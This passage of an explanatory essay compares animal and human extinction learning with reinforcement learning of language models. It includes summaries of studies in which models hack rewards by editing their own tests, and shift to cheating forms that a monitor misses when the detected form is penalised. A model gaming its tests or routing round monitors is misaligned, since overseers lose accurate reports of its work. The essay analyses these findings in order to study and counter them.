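- Plain endings: 0.2 × (−0.16) × (−0.8) = +0.0256

Individual batches won't balance exactly, so the teaser rate may become more erratic, but the errors won't consistently push it up or down. GRPO avoids even this because it calculates the baseline from the current group of rollouts.

The cancellation depends on the critic making its prediction before the model chooses an ending. Many critics make a new prediction after every token, and some methods reward a token by how much the prediction rises. Suppose the critic still predicts 1.2 after a teaser begins and 1 after a plain ending. Starting a teaser then has an advantage of +0.04 and ending plainly has an advantage of −0.16, the same as before the change. The lower score lowers the advantage of only the teaser's last token, so it does not yet discourage the model from starting one.

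In that version of training, the old push of +0.032 continues at full strength until the critic learns that teasers have lost their value. With methods that give more weight to the final reward, only part of the push continues. Either way, the model is still being trained on the teasers' old value, but the push is no stronger than before.

### Momentum

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, can also keep moving the weights in the old direction. Many optimisers use momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients. With a typical setting of 0.9, the new average is 90% the previous average and 10% the new gradient.

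Suppose the gradient has been steady at +1 and suddenly reverses to −1. After k steps the average is:

2 × 0.9ᵏ − 1

This stays positive for six steps and turns negative at the seventh. The overshoot is modest because the steps shrink from the start. Together, the six steps move the weights about as far as 2.4 steps did before the reversal.

In the running example, without a KL penalty, a reversal of equal size would replace the bonus of 0.2 with a penalty of 0.2. If each step changes the log-odds by the average push, the teaser rate would rise from 80% to about 81% and then fall. Zero reward pushes against teasers five times as hard as the old bonus pushed for them, so the rate would rise for one more step at most. Removing the bonus gives the longest overshoot, because no new push opposes the old one. The remaining momentum moves the log-odds as far as nine ordinary steps would, which raises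 the rate to about 84%, where it stays.

On a graph, the first of these cases would look like a very small burst. But the rate was already climbing by about half a percentage point per step while the bonus was in place, and it climbs more slowly after the change. A pigeon in an experiment usually responds at a steady rate before extinction begins, so any rise is new. In a training run that is still changing, the rate after the bonus is removed has to be compared with the previous trend. Momentum causes no overshoot if the developers wait until the teaser rate has levelled off, because the average push is then close to zero.

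Adam, a widely used optimiser, also divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which these figures leave out. This division can lengthen or shorten the delay, but it doesn't make the old direction more attractive.

### How a model could show a real burst

Curiosity is the one explanation that would apply directly to a training run, if developers built it into the reward. Some reinforcement learning systems receive an exploration bonus for outcomes they predict badly. Suppose the developers add a bonus of 1.5 times the gap between an answer's predicted and actual reward. As long as teasers reliably receive 1.2 and plain answers 1, there is no gap, so the bonus is zero.

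The developers then replace the teaser bonus with a penalty of 0.3. A teaser now earns 0.7 instead of the predicted 1.2, and the gap of 0.5 brings an exploration bonus of 0.75, which more than offsets the penalty. Teasers score 0.45 higher than plain answers, up from 0.2, and the push on the log-odds rises from +0.032 to +0.072. As the predictions improve, the gap closes, the push falls to −0.048, and the teaser rate declines. This would be a burst in the full sense, because the teaser rate climbs more steeply than before and then falls.

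The outcome depends on the size of the exploration bonus. If the developers had only removed the teaser bonus and set the multiplier at 0.5, the gap of 0.2 would count as 0.1, and teasers would keep becoming more common at half the old speed. None of the training methods described so far has an exploration bonus, so nothing in them would set off a burst of this kind.

A more common way to encourage exploration is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more outputs. If there are two possible endings, the bonus pulls the probability of each towards 50%, so it would lower a teaser rate of 80% and raise one of 10%. If developers increased the bonus when they stopped rewarding a fairly rare habit, the habit could become more frequent because of the bonus, and they could easily mistake that for a reaction to the lost reward.

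A model could also have learned to try harder after failing. Suppose its training includes tasks that allow several attempts, and it sees the result of each before making the next. If a second, more forceful attempt often succeeds, training will reinforce persistence after failure, much as regaining access to food reinforced bursts in the twenty rats. When the developers later make the simulated users ignore teasers, the model may respond with more of them.

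This surge would differ from the others in its timing. The model reacts to text it can read, so the extra teasers would appear in the first batch after the change, before any update to the weights. They would appear only after a turn in which a simulated user had ignored a teaser. Removing a hidden bonus from single-answer training would not produce them, because nothing in the text would show the model that a teaser had failed.

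The gradient formula has no term for frustration. A negative advantage makes the tokens in one rollout less probable, but it does not make the next rollout more vigorous. A model might write something that sounds frustrated when a user ignores it, because its training text includes many examples of frustrated people, but it would be responding to text in its context.

### Why occasional rewards leave little trace

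The persistence that follows intermittent reward should also be mostly absent. A bonus of 0.2 on a random half of all teasers has the same average effect as a bonus of 0.1 on all of them, so the habit takes longer to form than if every teaser earned 0.2. But once the teaser rate has reached 80%, the regularity of the earlier rewards no longer matters, because a gradient step doesn't depend on it.

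The optimiser creates one small exception, because irregular rewards make the gradients noisier and Adam takes smaller steps after noisy gradients. With common settings, its record of past noise takes hundreds of steps to fade, so a penalty might remove teasers somewhat more slowly after intermittent reward. The effect would probably be hard to detect because differences in answer quality already create so much noise.

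The effect could be larger if training shows the model a record of its earlier attempts and their results. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the model could learn to continue after ten failures, because a run of ten failures is common at that rate. It would then persist within a conversation or task even with its weights frozen.

### What a log would show

If the developers counted teasers after every training step, from shortly before the reward change until well after it, the possible causes of a rise would produce different patterns in the counts.

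| Cause | Pattern after the change |
|---|---|
| Critic that makes one prediction per prompt | More erratic rate, with no average rise |
| Critic that makes a prediction after each token | Old climb continues, then stops as the critic catches up |
| Momentum | Climb slows from the first step and ends within a few dozen |
| Large exploration bonus for prediction errors | Climb becomes steeper than before, then ends as predictions improve |
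| Small batches | Isolated high readings, with low ones about as often |
| Learned retrying | Immediate jump, only after failures the model can see |
| Freed turns | More teasers per conversation, but the same share of available turns |

Small batches are the most likely source of false alarms. If the true rate stays at 80% and each step has 100 answers, there is about a 40% chance that the measured rate will reach 88% in at least one of the next 20 steps. A developer who expects a burst could mistake that step for one without checking further. With 2,000 answers per step, the typical error falls from 4 percentage points to less than 1.

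Random variation in training can also make the model itself produce more attention-seeking outputs, and counting more outputs would only confirm that rise. Over repeated training runs, random drift should lower the rate about as often as it raises it, while an extinction burst should raise it soon after reward is withheld in most runs.

No published training run appears to have made this measurement. It would require a run in which reward first made a habit more common and then stopped, with the habit counted at every step afterward. Feng, Goodman and colleagues tracked how often their models admitted failure during reinforcement learning, but the models had learned to do so from examples, so there was no reward to take away. The experiment that rejected answers in English withheld reward from nearly everything its models wrote at first, but it had never rewarded them for writing in English,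 so it lacked the history of reward that an extinction experiment needs.

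## New forms that replace the old one

A training log that counts only teasers phrased as questions would not show that a model had switched to teasers phrased as statements. Behaviour analysts describe two ways another behaviour can replace one that is no longer reinforced. In response variation, new or rare forms appear, as when the girl on the sofa gave up calling her mother and began to sing. In resurgence, an older form returns because its replacement is no longer reinforced. A boy who has learned to ask politely may scream again when his father is too busy to answer polite requests.

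### Variation in rats

*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment by Antonitis. His rats had to poke their noses anywhere along a slot 50 centimetres wide and then go back for food. While food kept coming, they poked at much the same spot. When it stopped, their pokes spread out along the slot, and when it returned, the pokes clustered again.

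In their own experiment, Benavides and colleagues gave six rats five levers, of which only the middle one produced condensed milk. They measured the spread of the presses in bits, with p as the share of presses on each lever:

U = −Σ p log₂ p

A rat that presses only one lever scores 0, and one that presses all five equally scores about 2.3. A rat that makes half its presses on the middle lever and divides the rest evenly among the other four scores 2. The six rats scored between 0.1 and 1.3 while the milk was available, and each scored higher during extinction, between 1.1 and 2.

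A larger share of the rats' few remaining presses went elsewhere, but the rats were not more active. By the sixth session without milk, most pressed the middle lever less than once every two minutes. Part of the spread may also be due to the different chamber used for extinction, which had other lights and smells.

### Resurgence when therapists reward less

Clinicians see resurgence during functional communication training, which teaches a child to request, for example by handing over a card, the reinforcer that hitting or screaming used to bring. At first the therapist grants every request and gives nothing for the destructive behaviour. No parent can keep granting every request, so the therapist then gradually lengthens the periods when requests go unanswered.

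Briggs and colleagues, in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, reviewed the records of 20 people aged 2 to 19, most of whom had an intellectual disability. Destructive behaviour resurged in 19 of 25 courses of treatment (76%), including three of the four in which attention had maintained it. It resurged after 47 of the 111 individual steps in thinning reinforcement (42%). It always subsided again, but after eight of those 47 steps it matched or exceeded its average level before treatment.

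These percentages depend heavily on the criterion. Briggs and colleagues counted resurgence at a step if any of the first three sessions after it was worse than all of the last five before it. If eight sessions differ only by chance, the worst is among the last three in 3/8 of cases, or 38%, which is close to the 42% they found. The chance figure would be lower in practice, because many sessions probably had no destructive behaviour and so tied. Even so, we can't tell from the count how often scarcer rewards caused the return. The 76% also isn't comparable with the lower figures for extinction bursts, because resurgence only has to exceed the behaviour's level during treatment, not its level before treatment.

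A laboratory experiment by Diaz and colleagues, summarised by Benavides and colleagues, is easier to interpret. Rats first earned food by pressing the middle one of seven levers. The researchers then stopped rewarding presses and rewarded the rats for pulling a chain instead. When they stopped rewarding chain pulls too, the rats went back to pressing for a while, spreading their presses across the levers in a pattern similar to the one they had first learned.

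### A better alternative

Despite the risk of resurgence, rewarding an alternative makes extinction easier. The rats with a second source of food, for example, had smaller bursts. Extinction also helps establish the alternative. Kelley, Lerman and Van Camp (2002), in *The Effects of Competing Reinforcement Schedules on the Acquisition of Functional Communication*, taught three people to ask for what they wanted while their problem behaviour was still sometimes reinforced. For two of them, the training worked best when therapists also withheld the reinforcer for the problem behaviour, physically blocked the behaviour, or both.

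The drawback of a generous alternative is that there is more to take away later. Under one theory that Briggs and colleagues discuss, it is better to reward the alternative less often during treatment and to continue treatment for longer before making rewards scarcer. Another approach is to get the individual used to interruptions in the reward. Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) report in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* that resurgence is weaker if the individual has switched between equally long sessions with and without the alternative reward.

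### Three possible endings

Penalising one wording in a language model makes other wordings more probable. Which of them gains most in the long run depends on what the reward still favours.

Suppose the model in the running example ends 70% of its answers with a question teaser ("Want to know the mistake most people make?"), 10% with a statement teaser ("There's one mistake most people make.") and 20% plainly. ChatGPT's "If you want…" lines would count as statements here. The developers leave the bonus of 0.2 for all teasers in place but subtract 0.5 from answers with a question teaser. The network gives each ending a score, which determines its probability, and training changes that score as follows:

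push on an ending's score = its probability × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.81 at the start. If each step changes the scores by exactly the push, the mix of endings develops like this:

| Ending | Reward | First push | At the start | After 15 steps | After 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question teaser | 0.7 | −0.077 | 70% | 26% | 7% |
| Statement teaser | 1.2 | +0.039 | 10% | 30% | 73% |
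| Plain | 1 | +0.038 | 20% | 44% | 20% |

After 35 steps, question teasers have almost disappeared, but 80% of the answers still end with a teaser, the same share as at the start. A check after 15 steps would have looked encouraging even to a developer who counted both kinds of teaser, because plain endings become more common at first, while their reward is above average. As statement teasers spread, the average reward rises above 1 and plain endings become less common.

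If the developers had also removed the bonus, plain answers and statement teasers would both earn a reward of 1. Statement teasers would still gain some of the probability that question teasers lost, but the initial push toward plain answers would be twice as strong.

The rats spread their presses across the levers even though no lever produced a reward any longer. A model has no similar pressure to vary its endings when they all receive the same reward. In the three-ending example, statement teasers become more common because they still receive the bonus.

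Something like resurgence can also occur on a small scale. Suppose the developers notice the problem only when 93% of answers have statement teasers, 5% are plain and 2% have question teasers. They then apply the penalty of 0.5 to both kinds of teaser. Question teasers still earn 0.7, but their share doubles to about 4% before it falls. As statement teasers become less common, the other endings must become more common, and although plain endings gain most of the difference, question teasers briefly gain some too.

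### Penalties that follow the model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the list of penalties grows during training. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences supplied the reward. They measured quality separately with MindEval, which scores replies in simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

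With the reward model alone, the reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with short stories, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

In the runs with penalties, a second language model read a sample of 32 answers every five steps. It looked for bad habits in the answers that the reward model scored above average, and could add one penalty to a list. A third model checked every answer against the list, and each match lowered the answer's score by 0.5. A penalty stayed on the list until none of the sampled answers triggered it. Counselling quality in these runs peaked at 3.92 and ended at about 3.84. Because the model that proposed the penalties also judged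 the MindEval conversations, the researchers had two other models judge them again, and the advantage was similar or larger with both.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Some of the rarer habits, such as assuring patients that an exercise wouldn't be a burden, disappeared within a few steps. More common ones, such as asking several questions at once, became much less frequent but continued at a low rate until the end. Their penalties therefore had to stay, and the list tended to grow. In the run with stories, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, dropped, and added again at step 45.

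Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, target roughly the same habit of explaining at length why a symptom matters or an exercise works. This would fit the three-ending example if the reward model scored explanations highly and the policy kept finding wordings that the list didn't cover. But the model that wrote the list may also have divided one habit into five. The list's growth doesn't prove replacement either, because the average number of listed habits per reply almost tripled during training without any penalties, so some of them would have spread anyway.

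Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself, which is closer to bonus removal. They added about 15,000 comparisons to its roughly 30,000 training comparisons. In each new one, a good reply without the listed habits beat a reply with at least one of them. When they started the training again, quality still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits that appeared this time were new, including replies as short as "Night.", though stacked questions also came back. The usual test of a reward model did not reveal this, since the old and new versions predicted people's preferences almost equally well, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

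When the researchers trained on conversations with up to four replies from the model, they penalised, among other things, closing with a stock question such as "Anything else I can support you with?" Such questions are the closest thing to a teaser in the study, and the penalty suggests that a reward model can give higher scores to these endings even when the reward accounts for later turns.

### Penalties that reach only what a monitor detects

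The penalties in the counselling study could expand to cover new habits, but Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, examined a monitor with a permanent blind spot. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the program that tested it. Any solution that passed the returned test earned full reward, so the model could cheat by editing the test.

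The monitor caught every test that the model had rewritten to accept anything, but no other kind of cheating. Without countermeasures, the model rewrote tests this way in most of its answers. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, it stopped completely. But it now removed the check on which numbers a solution used, and did so in about 26% of its answers, compared with 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

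A very small model did the same with single words. It earned an extra 0.1 reward for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" in its answers to simple questions about colours, and the monitor flagged all of them except "indeed". When flagged answers were penalised, the model consistently used "indeed". A similar task rewarded flattering words such as "lovely" and "thrilled", but the monitor flagged only answers containing "beautiful". Across six tasks of this kind, cheating remained common despite the penalties, nearly all of it in forms that the monitor missed.

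Ward and colleagues proposed gradient routing as an alternative. They added two small groups of new parameters to the network. Training updated only one group on answers that the monitor flagged, and both groups on the rest. They then deleted the group that had learned from the flagged answers. The monitor never lowered the reward in the main training task, so the model had nothing to gain by switching to a form that the monitor couldn't detect.

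On the number puzzles, the resulting model cheated in fewer than 2% of its answers and was much better at solving them than before training. The undetectable kinds of cheating never became common, probably because the detectable kind already earned full reward, leaving little to gain from the others. Using this method on teasers would be nearly the opposite of tactical ignoring, because teasers would keep earning their bonus throughout training and the developers would then delete the parameters trained to produce them.

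The method often left the model worse at its task than a penalty did. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated so consistently that it never practised sorting, and gradient routing couldn't correct this. The researchers chose tasks in which penalties fail, so the 26% is not an estimate of how often penalties fail in ordinary training. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, whereas a developer would probably use a language model to recognise teasers.

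### Rewarding answers that end when they are done

Developers who reward good endings don't need a list of penalties covering every form that the reward still favours. If they add 0.5 to every answer that gives the user everything it should and then stops, the effect is the same as subtracting 0.5 from all other answers, since only relative reward matters. That includes answers with teasers nobody has thought of yet. In the three-ending example, this bonus would be enough without any penalty, because plain answers would earn 1.5 and both kinds of teaser 1.2.

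Differential reinforcement therefore makes sense for models as well as for children. Adults have to give a child another way to get attention, but developers only have to make sure a complete answer scores higher than the alternatives.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a complete answer. A scorer that rewarded every answer without a closing question would favour statement teasers and discourage a chatbot from asking how much a feverish child weighs. A better scorer would check whether the user could act on the answer without replying, or whether any question at the end was necessary. It would also check whether the answer left out something the model could have given at once. To test this, the developers could have a simulated user reply "yes, tell me" and see whether the next answer contains information that belonged in the first. The same scorer could catch the recipe without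 an oven temperature, which contains no suspicious phrase. Counting phrases is still an easy way to notice when a particular wording returns.

The main objection is that such a scorer would probably be a language model too, and the policy can learn to exploit it just as it exploits a reward model. The policy might learn to declare that an answer is complete when it isn't, or to stop too early, as in the reply "Night." The counselling study is a reason to take this seriously, because retraining its reward model to correct known faults mostly led to new ones.

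Judging what an ending does should at least make the scorer harder to exploit. A model can get past a list of phrases by using a synonym, but to get past a competent judge of completeness, it has to write an answer that looks complete and isn't. Developers can also revise the scorer during training, much as Baldo and colleagues revised their penalties. Their revisions didn't eliminate the bad habits, but replies at the end of the run averaged fewer than two, compared with more than four after training on the reward model alone.

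Another safeguard is a measure that is not used in training. MindEval revealed the decline in the counselling replies because the model was never rewarded for a high MindEval score. For teasers, developers could have people read a sample of answers and judge whether anything was missing. Ward and colleagues also suggest using some monitors for penalties and others for gradient routing, which would leave the second group out of the reward.

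Developers can also stop training before the exploitation becomes serious. In the counselling run without penalties, the best saved copy of the model scored 3.69, not far below the penalised run's final score of 3.84. But developers could have identified that copy only with a test that the model hadn't already learned to exploit.

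## Spontaneous recovery and other returns in people and animals

In resurgence, an old behaviour comes back because its replacement is no longer rewarded. An extinguished behaviour can also come back even when the replacement is rewarded as much as before. Researchers classify these returns by what changed between the end of extinction and the behaviour's return.

Suppose a boy used to whine at bedtime because it brought his father back upstairs. His father ignored the whining for two weeks, and it stopped.

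| Return | What changes after extinction | When the boy might whine again |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes away from extinction | On his first night home after a week at camp |
| Renewal | The surroundings change | On his first night at his aunt's house |
| Reinstatement | The reinforcer arrives whatever he does | The night after his father sat with him through a thunderstorm |
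| Rapid reacquisition | The behaviour earns the reinforcer again | Almost at once after his father gives in, though the habit first took weeks to form |

Rapid reacquisition is the only case in which the whining is rewarded when it returns. In the other cases, nobody has taught the boy to whine again, so some of his earlier learning must have survived the two weeks of ignoring.

### Time and surroundings

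*Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes a simple operant example of spontaneous recovery from an earlier experiment. University students played a video game in which they clicked a mouse to destroy enemy vehicles. While clicking worked, they clicked more than 100 times a minute. When it stopped working, they slowed to fewer than 20. Two days later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute, although clicking still didn't work.

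It is less clear how recovery depends on the length of the wait. Most of the evidence comes from Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal such as a tone comes before an event such as a shock, whatever the animal does. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, cite an experiment on rats that had stopped fearing such a signal and then spent up to 14 days in their home cages. More fear returned after longer waits. People don't reliably show this pattern. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) includes one study in which the delay made no difference and others in which recovery was weaker after two or four weeks than after a day.

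There is good operant evidence for renewal. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained 32 rats to press a lever for food. They used two kinds of chamber, one with striped walls and a Pine-Sol smell, the other plain with a lemon smell. Half the rats went through extinction in the chamber where they had learned to press, and half in the other kind. Every rat then spent ten minutes in each chamber without food.

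Rats that had learned to press for food in one chamber and stopped in another later pressed more than ten times as much in the first as in the second. This could be partly because pressing had earned them food in the first. That can't explain why rats that had learned and stopped in the same chamber pressed 67% more in the other one, where pressing had never earned them food and they had only received free food in one early session. All 32 rats pressed more outside the extinction chamber than inside it.

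Too little extinction does not seem to explain the increase. In a second experiment, rats that had 12 extinction sessions pressed less overall than rats that had four, but moving to the other chamber still raised their pressing by a similar amount.

The old order of preference can also return with the old behaviour. When Benavides and colleagues put their six rats back in the chamber where the middle lever had produced condensed milk, five of them pressed that lever more in the first session than they had at the end of extinction, though never at more than about a quarter of the old rate. Every rat's order of preference among the five levers was closer to its order at the end of training than to its order at the end of extinction. However, the rats pressed so rarely at the end of extinction that their order then was partly chance, which alone would make later orders resemble it less.

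In a second experiment with six other rats, any lever could produce milk, so each rat developed its own favourites. All six pressed more when they returned to the training chamber, and five of them pressed most on the lever they had favoured before. The rest of the pattern matched their earlier pressing less closely than in the first experiment.

### Free rewards and renewed rewards

A 1991 experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how researchers test for reinstatement. Hungry rats learned to press a lever over five days and then had five extinction sessions. The next day, the researchers put all the rats in the chamber without the lever and gave half of them free food. When the researchers returned the lever a day later, still producing no food, only the rats that had received free food went back to pressing it.

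Mason, Bernal-Gamboa and Nieto (2021), in *El restablecimiento de conductas operantes es reducido por el procedimiento de reactivación*, used a similar design with 16 rats and about 30 free pellets. Pressing rose in both groups, but because both had received free food and two days had passed between the tests, some of the rise could be spontaneous recovery.

Mason and colleagues gave half their rats ordinary 33-minute extinction sessions. The others had three minutes of extinction, a 20-minute break in their home cages, and then the remaining 30 minutes. Pressing returned less strongly in the second group. Some researchers think the brief session reopens the original memory so that the longer session can rewrite it. Mason and colleagues doubt this, because a rewritten memory should have left no pressing to return. They prefer the idea that the brief session becomes a signal that no food is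 coming, which helps the rat tell extinction from training.

Williams, Kim and Lattal (2019) point out in *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* that rapid reacquisition is the only kind of return that allows a direct comparison between training before and after extinction. If one rewarded trial has a bigger effect after extinction than it had on a beginner, extinction can't have returned the learner to its untrained state. Behaviorist Book Club's *Accurate and Rapid Reconditioning of Spaced Responding* summarises a 1964 operant experiment in which Reynolds trained laboratory animals to wait 20 seconds between responses, then stopped the rewards until responding dropped. Two rewards brought back both the slow rate and the timing. An untrained animal could hardly have learned to wait 20 seconds from two rewards.

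### Two disruptions at once

Outside the laboratory, these changes often happen together. A child who spends a long weekend with his grandparents has time away from treatment, and his grandparents may also not respond to his polite requests. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested whether spontaneous recovery and resurgence add up when both changes happen at once.

In the experiment, 80 students defended the coast of Andalusia from simulated enemy planes. At first, clicking one key shot the plane down. For the next 24 trials, that key did nothing and a second key worked instead. The students then had four test trials of four seconds each. One group of 20 took these after a two-day break. For another group, the second key no longer worked. A third group had both changes, and a control group had neither.

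Averaged over the four trials, use of the old key rose in every group except the control group. Students who faced both changes clicked it 19.7 times a minute. The averages of the two groups that faced only one change add up to 21.6, which wasn't significantly different, so the researchers call the effects additive.

That reading is reasonable, though loose. The sum counts any background clicking twice, so if the effects were additive, the combined result should fall slightly short of it, as it did. But with 20 students in a group, the test could easily have missed a moderate departure from additivity. On the first trial alone, neither single change raised use of the old key reliably above the control group's level. This makes sense for the students whose second key had failed, because they had to try that key before discovering that it no longer worked.

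Ritchey and colleagues found a different pattern when they combined a change of surroundings with the loss of the alternative reward. Together, the two changes brought back more of the old behaviour than the sum of their separate effects. At least one other study of this combination did not find this extra increase.

### Lapse and relapse

When whining returns, whether it will go away again matters more to a family than which change brought it back. Brown (2025), in *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”*, proposes that behaviour analysts borrow a distinction from addiction research. A lapse is a temporary return that fades if treatment continues, while a relapse is a prolonged return caused by a change in the consequences that maintain the behaviour.

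Renewal usually produces a lapse. In a review of 67 cases where the setting or the carer changed during treatment, problem behaviour rose in 45 and then declined over the following sessions. If the boy whines on his first night at his aunt's house and she ignores it, he will probably stop within a few nights. If she comes upstairs each time, the lapse becomes a relapse through rapid reacquisition.

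Brown argues that when other people supply the reinforcer, a lapse can become a relapse only if someone starts to reward the behaviour again. Smoking is different because each cigarette supplies its own reward. One cigarette in a bar may lead a former smoker to smoke in more and more places, even if nobody else rewards it.

Behaviour can also return when carers keep to the treatment. Brown cites a person whose severe self-injury fell by 99.9% during treatment and stayed very low for 32 months. It then rose abruptly and remained high for the next 12 months, although the carers had followed the treatment throughout. In other cases the behaviour comes back for a new reason. Of 22 cases in which people returned to intensive treatment after a relapse, about a fifth involved behaviour that had developed a function the first assessment hadn't found. For example, a girl who once screamed for attention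 might start school and discover that screaming also gets her out of work. Even if her parents ignored every scream, it wouldn't help, because screaming would still get her out of work.

The advice to continue treatment during a lapse is partly true by definition, since a return that didn't fade would count as a relapse. On the first bad night, parents can't tell a lapse from a relapse, but they can check whether something has recently changed and whether everyone is still following the plan.

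### Extinction as unlearning

Why anything returns at all depends on what extinction does to the original learning. One answer is that it simply undoes it. The usual statement of this idea is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a formula for Pavlovian learning:

new strength of a cue = old strength + learning rate × (what happened − what the animal predicted)

The prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and cues that are absent don't change. Count a shock as 1 and no shock as 0, and suppose that training has given a tone a strength of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, three trials without a shock have this effect:

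- Trial 1: 1 + 0.3 × (0 − 1) = 0.70
- Trial 2: 0.70 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.70) = 0.49
- Trial 3: 0.49 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.49) = 0.343

After 20 trials the strength is below 0.001, so under the formula the rat is almost the same as one that has never heard the tone. Two weeks in a home cage should make no difference, because the formula has no term for time, and a new room shouldn't matter either. A shock without the tone should leave the tone's strength unchanged, and teaching the rat to fear the tone again should take about as long as it did the first time. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, describe the rule's prediction that extinction erases the association as its main weakness.

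Paskewitz and colleagues reply that this criticism applies only if the rat pays no attention to the room. The original rule allowed for background cues, and including them changes the result. Suppose extinction takes place in a new room, which starts with a strength of 0. The tone and the room are both present on every trial, so they share the blame for each false prediction:

| | Tone | Room | Prediction (tone + room) |
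|---|---|---|---|
| Before extinction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After trial 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| After trial 2 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| After trial 3 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 |

The rat now shows almost no fear in this room, but the tone has kept more than half its strength. The room has become a safety signal that offsets the tone's remaining strength. With further trials, the tone settles at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. These sum to zero, so the rat's prediction is correct and it learns nothing more.

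Renewal follows because a third room lacks the safety signal, so the prediction goes back up to 0.53. Reinstatement follows too. In the version of the rule that Paskewitz and colleagues use, a prediction can't fall below zero, so one shock without the tone in the extinction room raises that room's strength by 0.3, from −0.47 to −0.17. The next tone in that room then produces a prediction of 0.36.

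The formula also explains why extinction in several rooms holds up better, as it did in an experiment with rats. If the rat has three more trials in another new room, the tone's value starts at 0.53, which nothing in the new room offsets, and falls to 0.28.

### Letting the safety signal fade

The rule still needs an addition to explain spontaneous recovery, because it changes nothing while the rat sits in its cage. Paskewitz and colleagues let only negative strengths decay, and set the loss at 0.2% of a strength's size per time step. If every strength shrank by the same proportion, as in ordinary forgetting, the tone and the room would continue to cancel each other almost exactly.

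After 1,000 steps, the room's value in the table has risen from −0.47 to −0.06. The tone's value is still 0.53, so the prediction has risen from 0.06 to 0.47 without any new shocks.

Independent evidence supports the asymmetry. In one experiment, animals learned that one signal meant a shock and another meant safety. After 35 days, the danger signal frightened them as much as it had after one day, but the safety signal calmed them less.

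The revised rule also has gaps. When researchers extinguish two signals at different times and then test them together in the same room, the signal extinguished earlier recovers more, although a fading safety signal from the room should affect both equally. The model also predicts that waiting should matter less when the test takes place outside the extinction room, which Paskewitz and colleagues believed nobody had tested.

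### Extinction as new learning

Mark Bouton, the psychologist who led the experiments with the striped chambers, had long argued that extinction mostly adds a second lesson and leaves the first in place. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, he compares an extinguished signal or action to a word with two meanings. A reader understands "bank" differently in a story about a river than in a story about a loan. Similarly, a lever can mean both "food" and "no food", and the context determines which meaning the rat acts on.

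In this account, a change of context can be the passage of time, the arrival of free food or the loss of an alternative reward, as well as a change in walls or smells. This lets one principle explain all the returns, including resurgence. The account also predicts that two changes of context should have a larger effect than one, as they did for the students in the shooting game. But a theory in which anything can count as a context is hard to refute, and Gershman and colleagues object that this one doesn't specify what a context consists of or when a new one begins.

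They propose that the animal infers it. In a latent-cause model, an animal assumes that hidden situations generate events, and it learns a separate association for each situation. When shocks stop, it can either weaken the old association or infer that it is in a new situation. A few surprises favour weakening the association. As surprises accumulate, a new situation becomes the better explanation, and most later learning applies to that situation, leaving the old association almost unchanged.

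The model explains spontaneous recovery by how the animal guesses which situation it is in. Before any other evidence, each past trial has a weight of 1 divided by the time since it happened, and a situation's weight is the sum of the weights of the trials the animal has assigned to it. Suppose a rat has one training trial on Monday and one extinction trial on Tuesday. On Wednesday, training has a weight of 1/2 and extinction has a weight of 1, so the rat gives the training situation a probability of about 33%. Thirty days after extinction, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the probability is 49%. It never reaches 50%, so recovery should always be incomplete. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that recovery seems to have been complete in a few experiments, which their theory can't explain.

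These figures leave out the possibility that the test is a new situation. If that possibility has a constant weight of 0.1, the probability of the training situation rises from 31% on Wednesday to 36% three days later, then falls to 19% thirty days after extinction. A latent-cause model can therefore fit the studies in which people's fear returned less after several weeks than after a day. An explanation based on fading safety signals would need some further kind of forgetting to fit them, because it assumes that the danger signal's strength never declines.

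The latent-cause account predicts that gradual extinction, in which shocks become rarer instead of stopping suddenly, should weaken the old association, because no single surprise is large enough to suggest a new situation. Rats that still received some shocks early in extinction did show less spontaneous recovery later. But Paskewitz and colleagues reproduced this result with another version of their rule, in which gradual extinction keeps the rat's attention on the tone and away from the room. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that gradual extinction reduces spontaneous recovery than it is for either theory of why.

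Both sets of equations describe Pavlovian fear and apply only roughly to operant behaviour. For example, a change of chamber often has little effect on a Pavlovian response, but Bouton and colleagues' rats pressed the lever less as soon as extinction began in a different chamber.

### Erased or suppressed?

According to these theories, when a child, a rat, a language model or any other learner stops doing something, extinction may have erased the behaviour or only suppressed it under some conditions. We can't tell which from the rate at the end of extinction, because a tone with a strength of 0.06 in a room that has no effect produces the same prediction as a tone with a strength of 0.53 in a room that cancels most of it.

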